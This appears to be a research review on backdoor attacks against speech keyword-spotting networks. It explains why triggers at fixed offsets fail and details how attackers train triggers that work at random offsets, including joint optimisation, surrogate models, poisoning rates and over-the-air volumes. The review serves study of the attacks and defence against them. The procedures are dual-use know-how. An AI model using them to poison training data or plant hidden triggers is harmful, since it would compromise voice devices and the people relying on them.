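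Each added layer widens a network's receptive field, the stretch of input that an output can depend on, so edge effects spread further inwards. In Kayhan and van Gemert's tests, a network with a receptive field of 33 pixels could locate a patch only near the border, while ResNet-18, which has a larger receptive field, could locate one 128 pixels from the border. A one-second clip has few places far from an edge. The two convolutional keyword spotters that Warlewski and colleagues built have receptive fields of 41 and 38 frames, at 16 ms per frame, so each output depends on more than 0.6 seconds of audio.

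Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small pictures on a black grid and trained a network to name the occupied cell using only the average output of each filter. It was right 100% of the time, even with 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the averages, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21.4%. The network had evidently learned different filters for different regions, so the pattern of averages revealed the location.

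Both experiments rewarded the network for learning position, but a trigger at a fixed offset doesn't. A filter that responds to the trigger anywhere fits the poisoned clips as well as one that responds only near the start. Which filter the network learns depends on its design and on chance, which may be why pooling let the trigger work at any position in the large audio network but not in the image classifier.

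### Small shifts and skipped steps

Most convolutional networks also skip steps to save computation. They may move a filter two frames at a time (a stride of two) or keep only the larger value in each pair of neighbours. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example in which a small shift changes the output. Keeping the larger value in each pair turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one step, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A global average of the outputs would be 0.5 before the move and 1 after it.

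A move by two steps would have left the average unchanged. Each further halving doubles the required move, so a network that halves its output three times is exactly consistent only for moves of eight frames, or 80 ms with a 10 ms step. The two spotters from Warlewski and colleagues reduce the time axis by factors of four and eight, which corresponds to 64 and 128 ms. The feature calculation has a similar effect because it starts a new frame only every 10 ms, but the overlap between frames reduces it.

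Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that a network with global pooling gives the same result after any shift if it never skips positions, ignoring edge effects. But in their tests of real image classifiers, one version of ResNet50 changed its answer for 29% of small pictures on a black background when they moved each picture by a single pixel. The figure was 14% when they instead moved the crop taken from a full picture.

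Skipped steps could therefore make a trigger less reliable at some offsets in a pooled network. But they don't explain well why the bird chirp failed at new offsets. Skipped steps should make the success rate rise and fall with the offset, but it stayed near zero from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Separate weights for each time step fit that result better.

Engineers can largely remove the problem. Zhang blurs the signal slightly before skipping steps, which makes both averages in the example 0.75. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, choose which steps to keep so that the classification is fully consistent under shifts, even before training. Such methods help a network recognise a word that comes slightly early or late, and would presumably help it recognise a trigger in the same way.

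### The last layers of current keyword spotters

Recent designs differ in the layers that matter here. The network in *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (Dhungana and Salehi, 2026) has three convolutional layers, whose output is flattened and passed to one fully connected layer. A fixed-offset trigger should stay tied to its position in such a network. This applies even more strongly to networks made only of fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each input frame from the first layer. Garai and Samui class 36.6% of the literature they surveyed as "DNNs", the category that includes these networks, but that figure is little guide to how many devices use them.

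Other current keyword spotters pool over time. Godavarti's new design and its convolutional baseline both take the maximum over time just before the final layer. In the new design, the earlier layers also combine frames according to how far apart they are, regardless of where they fall in the clip. A trigger learned at one offset would probably work at most others, without the dilution that averaging causes. Jakuš and Džapo's "Marvin" detector reduces the output of its 64 filters to one number per filter, which removes the time axis.

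The industry benchmark MLPerf Tiny uses a small convolutional network called DS-CNN for keyword spotting, and the standard DS-CNN ends in average pooling. According to MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, the network has 38,600 parameters. It is closer in size to the small pooled network that resisted the attack than to the large one that failed to resist it, so its response to a moved trigger is hard to predict.

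Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the network computes each frame's weight from its content. This could help a short trigger. Suppose the usual softmax formula sets the weights and the 12 trigger frames each score 3 points higher than the other 86. Each trigger frame then gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary frame, and together they make up 74% of the average instead of 12%. However, transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers, usually add a position code to every frame, so they can also learn where the trigger was. They are also still large for keyword spotting. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025) tried the smallest version of the Whisper speech model as its encoder, which alone has 7.6 million parameters.

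Recurrent spotters are also still in use. Warlewski and colleagues compared their networks with an LSTM of 27,147 parameters, and *Multirate State Space Models for End-to-End Processing of Pulse Density Modulated Speech* (2026) applies a newer kind of recurrent model to keyword spotting. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so no weight is tied to a particular offset. But its memory of a sound can fade. If it halves every 0.2 seconds, a trigger that ended 0.8 seconds before the end of the clip retains a sixteenth of its strength. Such fading would fit the earlier finding that an LSTM learned a short tone best at the end. A recurrent network can also track the time since the clip began, and so still tie the trigger to its offset.

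The fixed-offset failure is therefore well established for flattened convolutional networks but uncertain for many current networks. None of the tests described so far moved a trigger in an audio network with max pooling, attention or recurrence. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't tell which kind of network the owner will train, so they can't be sure that a trigger trained at one offset will work at others, because that depends on the network's last layers. An attacker who runs the training can choose those layers, or can place the trigger at random so that even a flattened network learns it at many offsets.

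## Training the trigger and the model together at random offsets

After their bird chirp failed at a new offset, Shi and colleagues built a trigger that works almost anywhere in a clip. Their attacker controls the training and can therefore place the trigger at random offsets and adjust its sound while the network learns. The researchers also added a penalty to help the network recognise the trigger during speech.

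### What the trigger has to do

They define the goal as

F(T(x, τ)) = y_adv for every τ in [0, n − l]

Here x is a clip of n samples and l is the length of the trigger in samples. T(x, τ) is the clip with the trigger mixed in, starting τ samples after the beginning. F is the backdoored model, which outputs a label, and y_adv is the label the attacker wants. A one-second clip at 16 kHz has n = 16,000 and a 0.1-second trigger has l = 1,600, so the offset τ can take 14,401 values.

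The upper limit n − l keeps the whole trigger inside the clip, so the condition doesn't cover windows that contain only part of the trigger. A device that listens continuously will produce such windows. Zhang and colleagues, including Shi, later used a broader definition, under which the model should detect the trigger even when it only partly matches the input.

The condition doesn't include the position of the word either, so a trigger could work at every offset in Speech Commands clips, where the word is mostly in the middle, and still fail in a live window that begins halfway through a word.

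### An earlier sound that needed no synchronisation

Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already set the same condition in *AdvPulse* for a different kind of attack, which uses adversarial sounds to exploit mistakes that an unpoisoned model makes. The attacker computes a sound that pushes a finished model's answer towards a chosen label. They don't interfere with the training but have to know the model's design and parameters.

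To make the sound work at any delay, Li, Wu and colleagues minimised an average:

minimise over δ: E[ L(f(x + δ shifted by τ), y_t) ]

Here f is the finished model, δ is the sound and y_t is the target label. The loss L falls as the model's confidence in the target label rises, and E is the average over the training clips and all delays from 0 to n − l. The full formula also has terms that keep the sound quiet and similar to a recording of birdsong. For each pass over the clips, the software picks one random delay and adds the sound to every clip at that delay. After each clip, it changes the sound slightly to lower the loss.

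One experiment tested half-second sounds on a small convolutional keyword spotter with ten commands. The model labelled 89.0% of ordinary clips correctly. The experiment covered every delay in steps of one millisecond, which gave 900,000 test mixtures. The model gave the target label for 96.8% of these on average, and for 86.1% in the worst case, where the sound had to turn "stop" into "on". In a smaller test with durations from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, the success rate climbed steeply with duration and exceeded 90% above 0.2 seconds.

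The method computes a separate sound for each pair of spoken word and target label, 90 in all, so an attacker who wants to turn a command into "on" has to know which command the person is about to give. Shi and colleagues wanted one sound that works for all words. They could change the model as well as the sound, so their training minimises the loss over both.

### A new offset in every epoch

In each pass through the training data, or epoch, Shi and colleagues draw a new offset for the trigger in every poisoned clip. This is a form of data augmentation, like the random time shifts in ordinary training, except that it moves only the trigger and not the word.

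If the attacker poisons 32 clips, about as many as in the chirp experiment, and draws a new offset for each clip in every epoch, 50 epochs of training include 1,600 placements of the trigger. For a 0.1-second trigger with offsets spread evenly over 0.9 seconds, about 180 of these placements lie within 50 ms of any given offset in the middle of the range. If the attacker drew the 32 offsets only once, three or four would lie that close, and the network could memorise those particular clips.

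With random offsets, a detector that checks only a few rows of the feature table no longer fits the training data. In a network that flattens its output, the weights for every time step receive some training on the trigger. The network has to learn the connection between trigger and label separately for each stretch of time, which the flattened network in *ROMAN* failed to do. A trigger that is easy to recognise makes this easier, which is one reason to adjust the trigger's sound as well as the model.

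### Adjusting the sound along with the model

Lan and colleagues explain that the attacker can't compute the best trigger before training the model, because the best waveform depends on what the backdoored model responds to, and the model only becomes backdoored by training on the trigger. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by optimizing the trigger and the model together. Their method requires access to the model and the whole training set.

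The mechanism is ordinary gradient descent, applied to the trigger as well as to the network. Training software already calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It can continue the calculation back through the feature table to the audio, because each step, from the Fourier transform to the logarithm, has a derivative. If x′ is the clip with the trigger in it, then

∂L/∂δ[k] = ∂L/∂x′[k + τ]

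so sample k of the trigger receives the gradient of the clip sample on which it landed. For example, sample 800 of the trigger lands on sample 10,720 of the clip when the offset is 9,920 samples (0.62 seconds), and on sample 2,080 when the offset is 1,280 samples (0.08 seconds). Both positions push the same trigger sample up or down. A change that helps only at 0.62 seconds gets little support from the other offsets, while a change that helps everywhere builds up from one step to the next.

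Joint training makes the trigger easier to detect while the network learns to detect it. This should help most when the trigger is quiet or short. Zhang and colleagues report that a trigger placed at various positions during training still loses much of its effect when it later appears at a position not used in training. They therefore optimised the trigger and the model together, varying the trigger's position over the full possible range. Their trigger was quieter than the background noise, so this loss was probably worse than it would be with an audible chirp.

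### The penalty for overlap with speech

With random placement, some triggers overlap the spoken word, where the voice can mask them. A network could still do well on average by detecting the trigger in the quiet parts of the clip.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues place the trigger in the same clip twice, once at an offset inside the word and once at an offset outside it. They then compare the network's internal representations of the two versions. An internal representation is the list of numbers that the network computes before it chooses a label. In simplified notation, the penalty is

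λ · ‖h(T(x, τ_in)) − h(T(x, τ_out))‖²

where h is the internal representation, τ_in and τ_out are the two offsets, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the representation had only two numbers, say (1.2, 0.9) with the trigger inside the word and (2.0, 0.5) with the trigger outside, the squared error would be 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. Training reduces this figure, so the two lists become more alike.

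The ordinary loss already trains the network to output the attacker's label in both cases, but it constrains only the final answer. The network could reach that answer through different internal computations for the two versions, and the one for the trigger under speech might work for the training voices but fail for new ones. The penalty encourages the network to process the harder version like the easier one. The network can do this by getting better at detecting the trigger under the voice, or by responding less to the voice once it has detected the trigger, and either change would help the attacker. It can't make all representations identical, because it still has to tell the words apart in the clean clips.

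Both versions contain the same recording, but they differ in the trigger's offset and its overlap with speech. The penalty therefore trains the network to tolerate both changes together, so it is hard to tell how the penalty affects tolerance to each change alone.

### One clip in one training step

In this example, which uses invented numbers, somebody says "left" between 0.35 and 0.75 seconds into a clip. The attacker uses a 0.1-second trigger to try to make the model classify the clip as "off".

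The software draws an offset of 0.62 seconds, so the trigger runs from 0.62 to 0.72 seconds and overlaps the end of the word. It adds the trigger to the audio, computes the feature table and passes the table through the network, which gives "off" a probability of 0.3. The usual loss is then −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11.

For the penalty, the software also makes two versions of the clip, one with the trigger at 0.5 seconds, inside the word, and one with it at 0.1 seconds, before the word. It passes both through the network and adds the squared difference between their representations to the loss. The loss also includes clean clips with their correct labels, because the model must keep working normally without the trigger.

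The software then calculates the gradients and slightly changes the network's weights and the trigger's waveform. The next poisoned clip gets the updated trigger at a different offset. When "left" comes up again in the next epoch, the trigger may start at 0.08 seconds, and by then both the waveform and the network have changed many times.

Training produces a model and a trigger sound. The attacker needs both because the model has learned to respond to that specific waveform.

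### Success at a hundred offsets per clip

Shi and colleagues tested three command models with vocabularies of 10 and 30 words. Lan and colleagues describe them as a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a ResNet (a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between layers). Shi's team added the trigger to each test clip at 100 random offsets. The attack success rate was between 98.96% and 99.99%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

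A hundred offsets per clip is a fairly dense test. With a 0.1-second trigger, the offsets are 9 ms apart on average, about one row of a typical feature table. Any stretch of the clip where the trigger never works is also likely to be short. If all the failures behind the lowest figure, 98.96%, occurred in one stretch, it would cover about 1% of the possible offsets, or roughly 9 ms.

The trigger was less reliable inside speech, where it succeeded about 93% of the time. This figure is hard to reconcile with the averages unless it comes from a harder test. If the trigger succeeded 93% of the time at every offset inside the word and always succeeded elsewhere, it could average 98.96% only if at most about 15% of the random offsets fell inside the word. Spoken commands usually take up more of a one-second clip than that. Either way, speech remains the main difficulty, even after training with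 a penalty designed for it.

Other researchers have since used the attack as a baseline, calling it PIBA (position-independent backdoor attack). *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) ran it on four other models with 1% of the training clips poisoned, and averaged each result over three runs. In the table, KWT is a transformer and EAT is an end-to-end speech network.

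| Model | Words | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | 93.68% | 93.54% | 95.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.11% | 94.32% | 96.43% |
| KWT | 10 | 91.35% | 90.21% | 96.24% |
| EAT | 10 | 93.33% | 93.21% | 97.32% |
| LSTM | 30 | 92.62% | 92.51% | 95.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 30 | 95.20% | 93.21% | 98.34% |
| KWT | 30 | 91.13% | 90.62% | 94.21% |
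| EAT | 30 | 94.51% | 94.33% | 92.12% |

These rates are high but lower than the original ones, and the ResNet-18 with 30 words lost two percentage points of clean accuracy. The comparison assumes an attacker who only supplies data and knows nothing about the model, yet it refers to the original paper for PIBA's settings, so it is unclear how much joint training the rerun involved. A difference in joint training could explain the lower rates. The results suggest that the attack also works on transformers, but they don't include the success rate at each offset.

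*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested PIBA on similar models, along with three other attacks that add noise or a sound to the clip. As a group, these attacks succeeded less than 99% of the time on average, changed clean accuracy by more than 1% and needed 300 to 500 poisoned clips per trigger. The number of poisoned clips matters little to an attacker who runs the training, because nobody else has to see them. The main limit on the poisoning rate is then the loss of clean accuracy, which a customer could notice.

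The same applies to how the poisoned clips sound. Shi and colleagues call their triggers unnoticeable, but Lan and colleagues object that the trigger is audible and that no listening study tested the claim. In the 2023 comparison, ten people judged five poisoned clips from each attack, and nobody found any of the PIBA clips natural. Sounding unnatural would be a serious weakness in a public dataset that people might check by ear. It matters less when the attacker keeps the training clips private and plays the trigger in a room, where people may ignore a chirp.

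### Which change made the difference

The moved chirp succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, compared with roughly 99% for the main attack. Besides random placement, the main attack used a different poisoning rate, an optimised waveform and the speech penalty, so we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Lan and colleagues provide a better comparison, although their attacker only supplies data and leaves the labels unchanged. They tested an ordinary whistle at a fixed offset, the same kind of whistle at random offsets, and an optimised trigger at random offsets. The success rates, in that order, were 36.17%, 56.65% and 99.83% on Speech Commands, and 25.76%, 56.33% and 98.29% on a set of Persian football terms. Random placement raised the success rate considerably, but optimising the waveform raised it more on both datasets.

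These proportions probably don't carry over to other triggers. By default, Lan and colleagues used triggers with only a thousandth of the clip's energy, and a whistle that quiet is hard to learn wherever it occurs. Leaving the labels unchanged made the trigger even harder to learn, because a poisoned clip of "off" already contains the word "off", so the network can fit it without using the trigger.

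An ordinary sound can do much better when it is loud and the attacker changes the labels. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) attacked a speaker-identification model with clicks from everyday objects such as pens and keyboards. The clicks lasted 220 ms and were about as loud as the average speech in the training set. They inserted them at random positions and did not optimise the waveform. With one click and one target speaker, the attack succeeded 97.49% of the time after they poisoned 0.85% of the training segments. Clean accuracy was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for the unpoisoned model.

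Volume also mattered in this task. When Fortier and colleagues varied the click's volume during training, it succeeded 93.32% of the time with twice the energy of average speech, but 84.83% with half. The network they attacked, ECAPA-TDNN, also pools its output over time, which probably helped the clicks work at any position. The result shows that joint optimisation isn't always necessary, though not that a plain click would do as well in a flattened keyword spotter. In the earlier image experiments, too, random changes to the poisoned pictures were enough to make an ordinary square work after a flip.

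Joint optimisation also makes it harder to tell how much of an attack's success comes from the backdoor. *AdvPulse* showed that an optimised half-second sound can fool an unpoisoned keyword spotter at almost any delay. An optimised trigger could therefore succeed partly through weaknesses that the model would have had without poisoning. One way to check is to train a clean model with the same design and play it the finished trigger. If the clean model often gives the attacker's label too, less of the attack's success is due to the poisoning.

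I expect this effect to be smaller for a short trigger that has to work for every word, because the adversarial sounds had to be longer than 0.2 seconds to exceed 90% and each was made for a single spoken word. But the effect may not be zero, especially for long triggers.

### Live voices and the meaning of "streaming"

Shi and colleagues also tested their trigger on the live speech of four people, at several offsets. Four people is a small sample, and differences in voice, volume and speaking speed all affect how well a trigger works when it overlaps speech. Separate figures for each offset are more useful than a single average, which could hide a failure during the spoken word. Lan and colleagues reviewed four earlier attacks that use a single trigger sound for all clips. They list Shi and colleagues' attack as the only one of the four that works at any position, and as one of those that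 work over the air.

The *AdvPulse* experiments tested optimised sounds in real rooms. To prepare the sounds, Li, Wu and colleagues simulated playback with 218 measured room responses, which describe how a room reflects sound, and 92 recordings of background noise. They also restricted the sounds to frequencies between 50 Hz and 8 kHz. They then played the sounds from one loudspeaker at uncontrolled moments while another played commands. The attack on the command model succeeded in 205 of 225 trials in one office set-up, 207 of 225 in another, and 195 of 225 in an apartment.

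For the live test, four people spoke commands into a phone while the trigger played from a laptop or from a loudspeaker one metre away. The attack failed in only 3 of 240 trials, but it was less reliable when the trigger was quieter or farther away. With one speaker's voice at about 60 to 62 decibels, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with the trigger at 55 decibels, in 47 at 50 decibels and in 32 at 45 decibels, which was close to the background noise. In a separate test with the volume fixed at the source, the success rate was 100% at one metre and 62% at five.

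Because these sounds attack an unpoisoned model, the results don't transfer directly to a backdoor. But they suggest that an attack can work in a real room without a known starting time if the sound is loud enough. A very quiet trigger may lose more of its effectiveness when played over the air. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 98.2% for digital mixtures but only above 81.0% over the air.

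Both Shi and colleagues and Li, Wu and colleagues target streaming speech, which arrives live and which the attacker can't prepare for. Their large digital tests imitate this by placing the trigger at a random offset in each of a set of separate clips. This is a sensible test of whether the trigger needs to be synchronised, but every clip contains the whole trigger and the model makes only one decision per clip. A live device makes repeated decisions on overlapping windows, some of which may contain only part of the trigger.

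## Random offsets when the attacker only supplies data

Shi and colleagues made their trigger work at any offset by drawing new offsets in every epoch and adjusting the trigger to the network as it learned. An attacker who only supplies data can do neither, because the victim runs the training. In Lan and colleagues' *FlowMur*, the attacker instead computes the trigger on a separate model, then adds it to each poisoned clip at a random offset that stays the same throughout the victim's training.

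The attacker alters only clips of the target word, "off" in the examples below, and leaves their labels unchanged.

### Computing the trigger on a surrogate model

The attacker collects recordings of other words, adds the "off" clips, and trains an ordinary keyword spotter, called the surrogate model, on the whole collection. In the main Speech Commands experiment, the victim's model recognized ten words and the attacker had recordings of 25 others, so the surrogate had 26 classes. The surrogate was a small convolutional network, and the victim's model was a larger one.

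The attacker then computes the trigger much as in *AdvPulse*, by minimising the loss for the label "off" over all clips and offsets, but uses the surrogate instead of the model under attack. The surrogate doesn't change during this search.

A half-second trigger in a one-second clip at 16 kHz has 8,001 possible offsets. The software picks one at random for each clip in each pass. Lan and colleagues made 1,000 passes through the clips, so each clip received the trigger at up to 1,000 offsets.

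Models trained on similar data tend to respond to similar features, and Lan and colleagues rely on this. Their trigger may therefore push the victim's model towards "off" even without poisoning.

The search also makes up for a gap in the poisoned data. The attacker can alter only "off" clips, so the victim's network never trains on the trigger combined with "left" or "stop", the words that the trigger must later override. The surrogate's data include 25 other words, so the search favours a sound that works over many different words.

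The surrogate doesn't need to resemble the victim's model closely. Lan and colleagues tested all 16 surrogate-victim pairings of four designs: two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a recurrent network. On Speech Commands, the attack success rate ranged from 92.85% to 99.95%. It was lowest when the victim used the recurrent network, even if the surrogate was recurrent too. On a set of Persian football terms, the lowest rate was 78.33%. The attacker could also use a small vocabulary. Against a victim model with thirty words, recordings of five other words were enough for a 99.74% success rate.

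These tests somewhat favour the attacker, because the surrogate's recordings came from the same collection as the victim's and were made the same way, though with different words. An attacker who has to gather recordings elsewhere might get a weaker trigger.

### One random offset per clip

By default, Lan and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class. If the ten classes were equally large, that was about 1,600 clips, or 7% of the whole training set. The success rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest rate they tried, 10% of the class, or roughly 230 clips. When they poisoned nearly the whole class, clean accuracy dropped sharply because the network had hardly any clean examples of the target word left. The drop was smallest for the optimised trigger. Lan and colleagues attribute this partly to the random offsets, which leave different parts of the word undisturbed in different clips.

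Random placement needs far fewer clips than this to cover the possible offsets. Suppose an attacker adds a 0.1-second trigger to 100 clips, starting anywhere in the first 0.9 seconds. Evenly spaced offsets would be about 9 ms apart, less than one row of a feature table with 10 ms steps. Random offsets are less even, and the widest gap between neighbours would average about 46 ms, but a trigger in the middle of that gap would still be only about 23 ms from an offset used in training.

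Having few examples at each offset is probably a bigger problem than the gaps. With 100 clips, only about one trigger starts in any given 10 ms, and that clip keeps the same offset in every epoch. Over 50 epochs, the network trains on 100 different placements, compared with up to 5,000 if the attacker could redraw the offsets each epoch. A flattened network could then memorise the individual clips instead of learning the sound. The main experiment largely avoids this because the triggers in its 1,600 clips all start within a half-second range, which gives about 32 clips for every 10 ms.

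The attacker also adjusts the trigger's volume to each clip, because a faint noise that goes unnoticed in a noisy recording can stand out in a quiet one. The scaling factor is

s = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖/‖δ‖

where SNR is the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and ‖x‖² and ‖δ‖² are the energies of the clip and the trigger. The default of 30 dB gives the trigger a thousandth of the clip's energy.

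In a listening test, 20 volunteers judged whether clips were clean or suspicious. They rated 78.4% of untouched clips as clean, compared with 68% of clips with the optimised trigger and under 20% of clips with a whistle as the trigger.

### A whistle at a fixed offset and at random offsets

The whistles came from *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, an earlier paper by Xin, Lyu and Ma. They used everyday sounds as triggers, so that a backdoor might activate without anybody playing a special sound. They poisoned 5% of the training clips and changed their labels. With ten words and a one-second trigger, a whistle succeeded 99.94% of the time against a convolutional network and 99.97% against an LSTM. Rain and a bird call succeeded 96% to 99% of the time.

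These triggers filled the entire clip, so they had no offset to vary. In a separate test with the sound of rain, a 0.1-second trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the procedure always starts the trigger at the first sample of the clip, so this result applies only to an offset of zero. A real bird call can start at any moment, so accidental activation is more plausible for sounds that last, such as rain or the cicadas that Xin and colleagues used in a test with recorded voices.

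Lan and colleagues left the labels unchanged when they compared the two whistles with their optimised trigger. Besides the two keyword datasets, they used longer spoken commands, such as "put on the music", and a speaker identification task. The table gives the attack success rates for all four tasks.

| Task | Clip length | Trigger length | Whistle, fixed offset | Whistle, random offsets | Optimised trigger |
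|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 1 s | 0.5 s | 36.17% | 56.65% | 99.83% |
| Persian football terms | 1.25 s | 0.625 s | 25.76% | 56.33% | 98.29% |
| Longer commands | about 2 to 4 s | 1.5 s | 9.19% | 43.59% | 89.05% |
| Speaker identification | 3 to over 10 s | 2.5 s | 14.43% | 59.49% | 98.20% |

The two whistle columns use the same sound and poisoning rate, so comparing them isolates the effect of placement. Random placement added 20 percentage points on Speech Commands, 31 on the Persian terms, 34 on the longer commands and 45 on speaker identification.

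The meaning of these gains depends on where the trigger was in the test clips, which Lan and colleagues don't specify. They probably used random offsets for all three triggers. If they had tested the fixed whistle at its trained offset, it should have done at least as well as the randomly placed one, because a sound that always comes at the same point is easier to learn.

A second experiment, in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It also left the labels unchanged, and used a short car horn to make a speech model mistake "activate" for "deactivate". It compared horns at the start, at the end and at random positions, apparently with the same placement rule in training and testing. With 5% of the eligible clips poisoned, the attack success rate was 79.5% for horns at the start and 5.1% for horns at random positions. With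 20% poisoned, the rates were 99.7% and 6.0%.

A constant position isn't enough, since a horn at the end had a success rate of at most 18.9% at five of the six poisoning rates. Li Xinyuan and colleagues point out that the start is also where people say the word under attack. The results are also erratic, with random placement reaching 94.7% at a poisoning rate of 10%. When they ran a promising attack ten times at 1.5% poisoning, changing only the random seed, the success rate averaged 71.7% with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. Small differences between single runs in their comparison therefore mean little, but the start did better at every poisoning rate.

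If Lan and colleagues did test at random offsets, the fixed whistle's scores also make sense. On Speech Commands, a half-second whistle placed at the start of the clip in training would overlap its trained position by half its length on average. That may be why it still worked 36.17% of the time, while the moved bird chirp worked at most 5% of the time. The average overlap would be only 30% for a 1.5-second whistle in a four-second clip, and 17% for a 2.5-second whistle in a ten-second clip. The success rates were lower on the two tasks with longer clips, although they don't follow these percentages exactly.

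Low volume may explain less of the whistles' weakness than the 30 dB default suggests. It is unclear whether Lan and colleagues made the whistles as quiet as the optimised trigger, and volunteers in the listening test found the whistles far more suspicious. Another likely cause is that the network learned the whistle only on top of the target word, and the whistle had not been optimised on a surrogate model to work with other words.

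The longer commands are the hardest case for the optimised trigger, and the results for them are the least certain. Lan and colleagues had only about 100 recordings of each of the 18 commands. They expanded about 1,900 originals to 51,624 clips by changing the volume, pitch and speed. If altered copies of the same recording ended up in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than it looks.

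### Did the trigger need random offsets too?

The comparison has no optimised trigger at a fixed offset, so it doesn't show how much the random offsets in the search contribute to the trigger's success. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) tested the effect of random time shifts on a sound that fools unpoisoned models, comparing a version trained with them to one trained without them.

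On Speech Commands, the version without shifts succeeded 35% of the time when perfectly aligned and less than 15% of the time at every other alignment. The version with shifts stayed between about 30% and 37% throughout, so tolerating misalignment barely reduced its success rate. The pattern was similar, with lower rates, when the attacker had no access to the model under attack, as in *FlowMur*. The success rate fell from 13% to below 8% without shifts and stayed between about 15% and 20% with them.

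These sounds work without a backdoor, and poisoned clips at many offsets could make up for some of the lost tolerance. But the result suggests that random placement helps both when the attacker computes the trigger and when they add it to the clips.

### Short triggers and long ones

A half-second trigger in a one-second clip is an easy case for position independence, because it always covers the middle of the clip if it lies completely inside. A network could therefore detect a steady whistle by checking only the middle rows of the feature table. The optimised trigger is a noise that changes over time, so those rows contain a different part of it at each offset, but they always contain some part of it.

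The speaker test is stronger evidence here because a ten-second recording is long enough for a 2.5-second trigger to fall at positions that don't overlap. The optimised trigger still succeeded 98.20% of the time over the whole test.

Lan and colleagues also varied the trigger's duration from 0.1 to 1 second on Speech Commands. All three triggers worked better as they got longer, but at 0.1 seconds the randomly placed whistle was more effective than the optimised trigger. They say this is because a whistle is distinctive even when it is very short, and because a shorter trigger has more possible offsets, which makes the search for a good sound harder.

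The number of possible offsets probably adds less to the difficulty than the number of samples the attacker can adjust. A 0.1-second trigger has 1.8 times as many possible offsets as a half-second one, but only a fifth as many adjustable samples. Shorter sounds were also less successful in *AdvPulse*.

The features may also have favoured the whistle. Lan and colleagues used frames of 128 ms, each longer than the whole trigger. A frame's power spectrum retains little information about the order of events inside the frame, so a short noise loses much of its fine structure. A whistle would lose less because its energy is concentrated in a narrow band of frequencies.

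Loudness can't easily explain the result. The scaling formula fixes the trigger's total energy, so a shorter trigger has more power while it plays. At 30 dB, a half-second trigger has about 1/500 of the clip's average power, and a 0.1-second trigger has 1/100. If Lan and colleagues kept the default setting, the short optimised trigger had five times the power of the half-second version but still did worse than the whistle.

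The success rates of the two whistles converge when the whistles are long enough to fill most of the clip, because a random offset is then never far from a fixed one.

### Playing the trigger in a room

Lan and colleagues tested the attack over the air in a laboratory room with background noise of about 38 dB and in a restaurant with about 50 dB. For the first test, they mixed the trigger into recorded commands, played the mixture from a phone and recorded it on a laptop one metre away. On Speech Commands, the attack succeeded 82.67% of the time in the laboratory and 63.56% in the restaurant. On the Persian terms, the rates were 80.48% and 60.69%. This test measures how well the trigger survives echoes, noise and the two devices. It is a weak test of timing, because the mixing had already fixed the trigger's position relative to the word.

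The model's clean accuracy on Speech Commands was 72.69% in the restaurant, compared with 94.81% in the laboratory. To prepare for such conditions, the attacker adds background noise while computing the trigger and also adds it to the poisoned clips. At one metre in the laboratory, adding the noise raised the attack success rate by 8.06 percentage points and clean accuracy by 7.41.

For the live test, six people spoke each command ten times in the laboratory while a phone one metre away played the trigger. The success rate was at least 79% for every speaker and 81.48% overall, which is 440 successes in 540 trials if the target word was excluded. The timing varied naturally, since nobody can start a word at exactly the same moment each time. But the model classified recordings made for the test rather than a continuous stream, and Lan and colleagues don't break down the results by offset or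 by overlap with the word.

The success rate depended strongly on the trigger's volume:

| Trigger volume | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 45 dB | 57.96% |
| 50 dB | 79.63% |
| 55 dB | 81.48% |
| 60 dB | 92.96% |
| 65 dB | 94.07% |

The default volume was 55 dB for both the speech and the trigger, but in the digital tests the trigger was far quieter than the speech. The listening test therefore supports the claim that the poisoned training clips are inconspicuous, but it doesn't show that people in the room would miss the trigger during an attack. To succeed more than 90% of the time, an attacker would have to play a half-second burst of noise louder than a normal conversation.

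### The victim's own time shifts

An attacker who only supplies data chooses the trigger offsets before training begins. Common training recipes then vary these offsets by randomly shifting each clip by up to 100 ms, with a new shift in every epoch. This restores some of the variation that the attacker can no longer add after handing over the data.

In the earlier example of 100 clips with a 0.1-second trigger, the shifts spread each clip's trigger over a 200 ms range instead of leaving it at a single offset. Away from the ends of the clip, about 22 of the 100 clips cover any given offset, so even the widest gaps between the original offsets disappear. Over 50 epochs, the network again trains on up to 5,000 placements, and memorising particular clips becomes harder.

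An attacker who uses a fixed offset gains less, because the shifts never move the trigger far. If every trigger starts at 0.05 seconds, about a quarter of the shifts move the clip far enough left to cut off the start of the trigger, so the network also trains on some truncated triggers.

The shifts still move the trigger and the word together. If the trigger covers the end of "off" in a poisoned clip, it does so in every epoch, so the network learns only one combination of trigger and speech from that clip.

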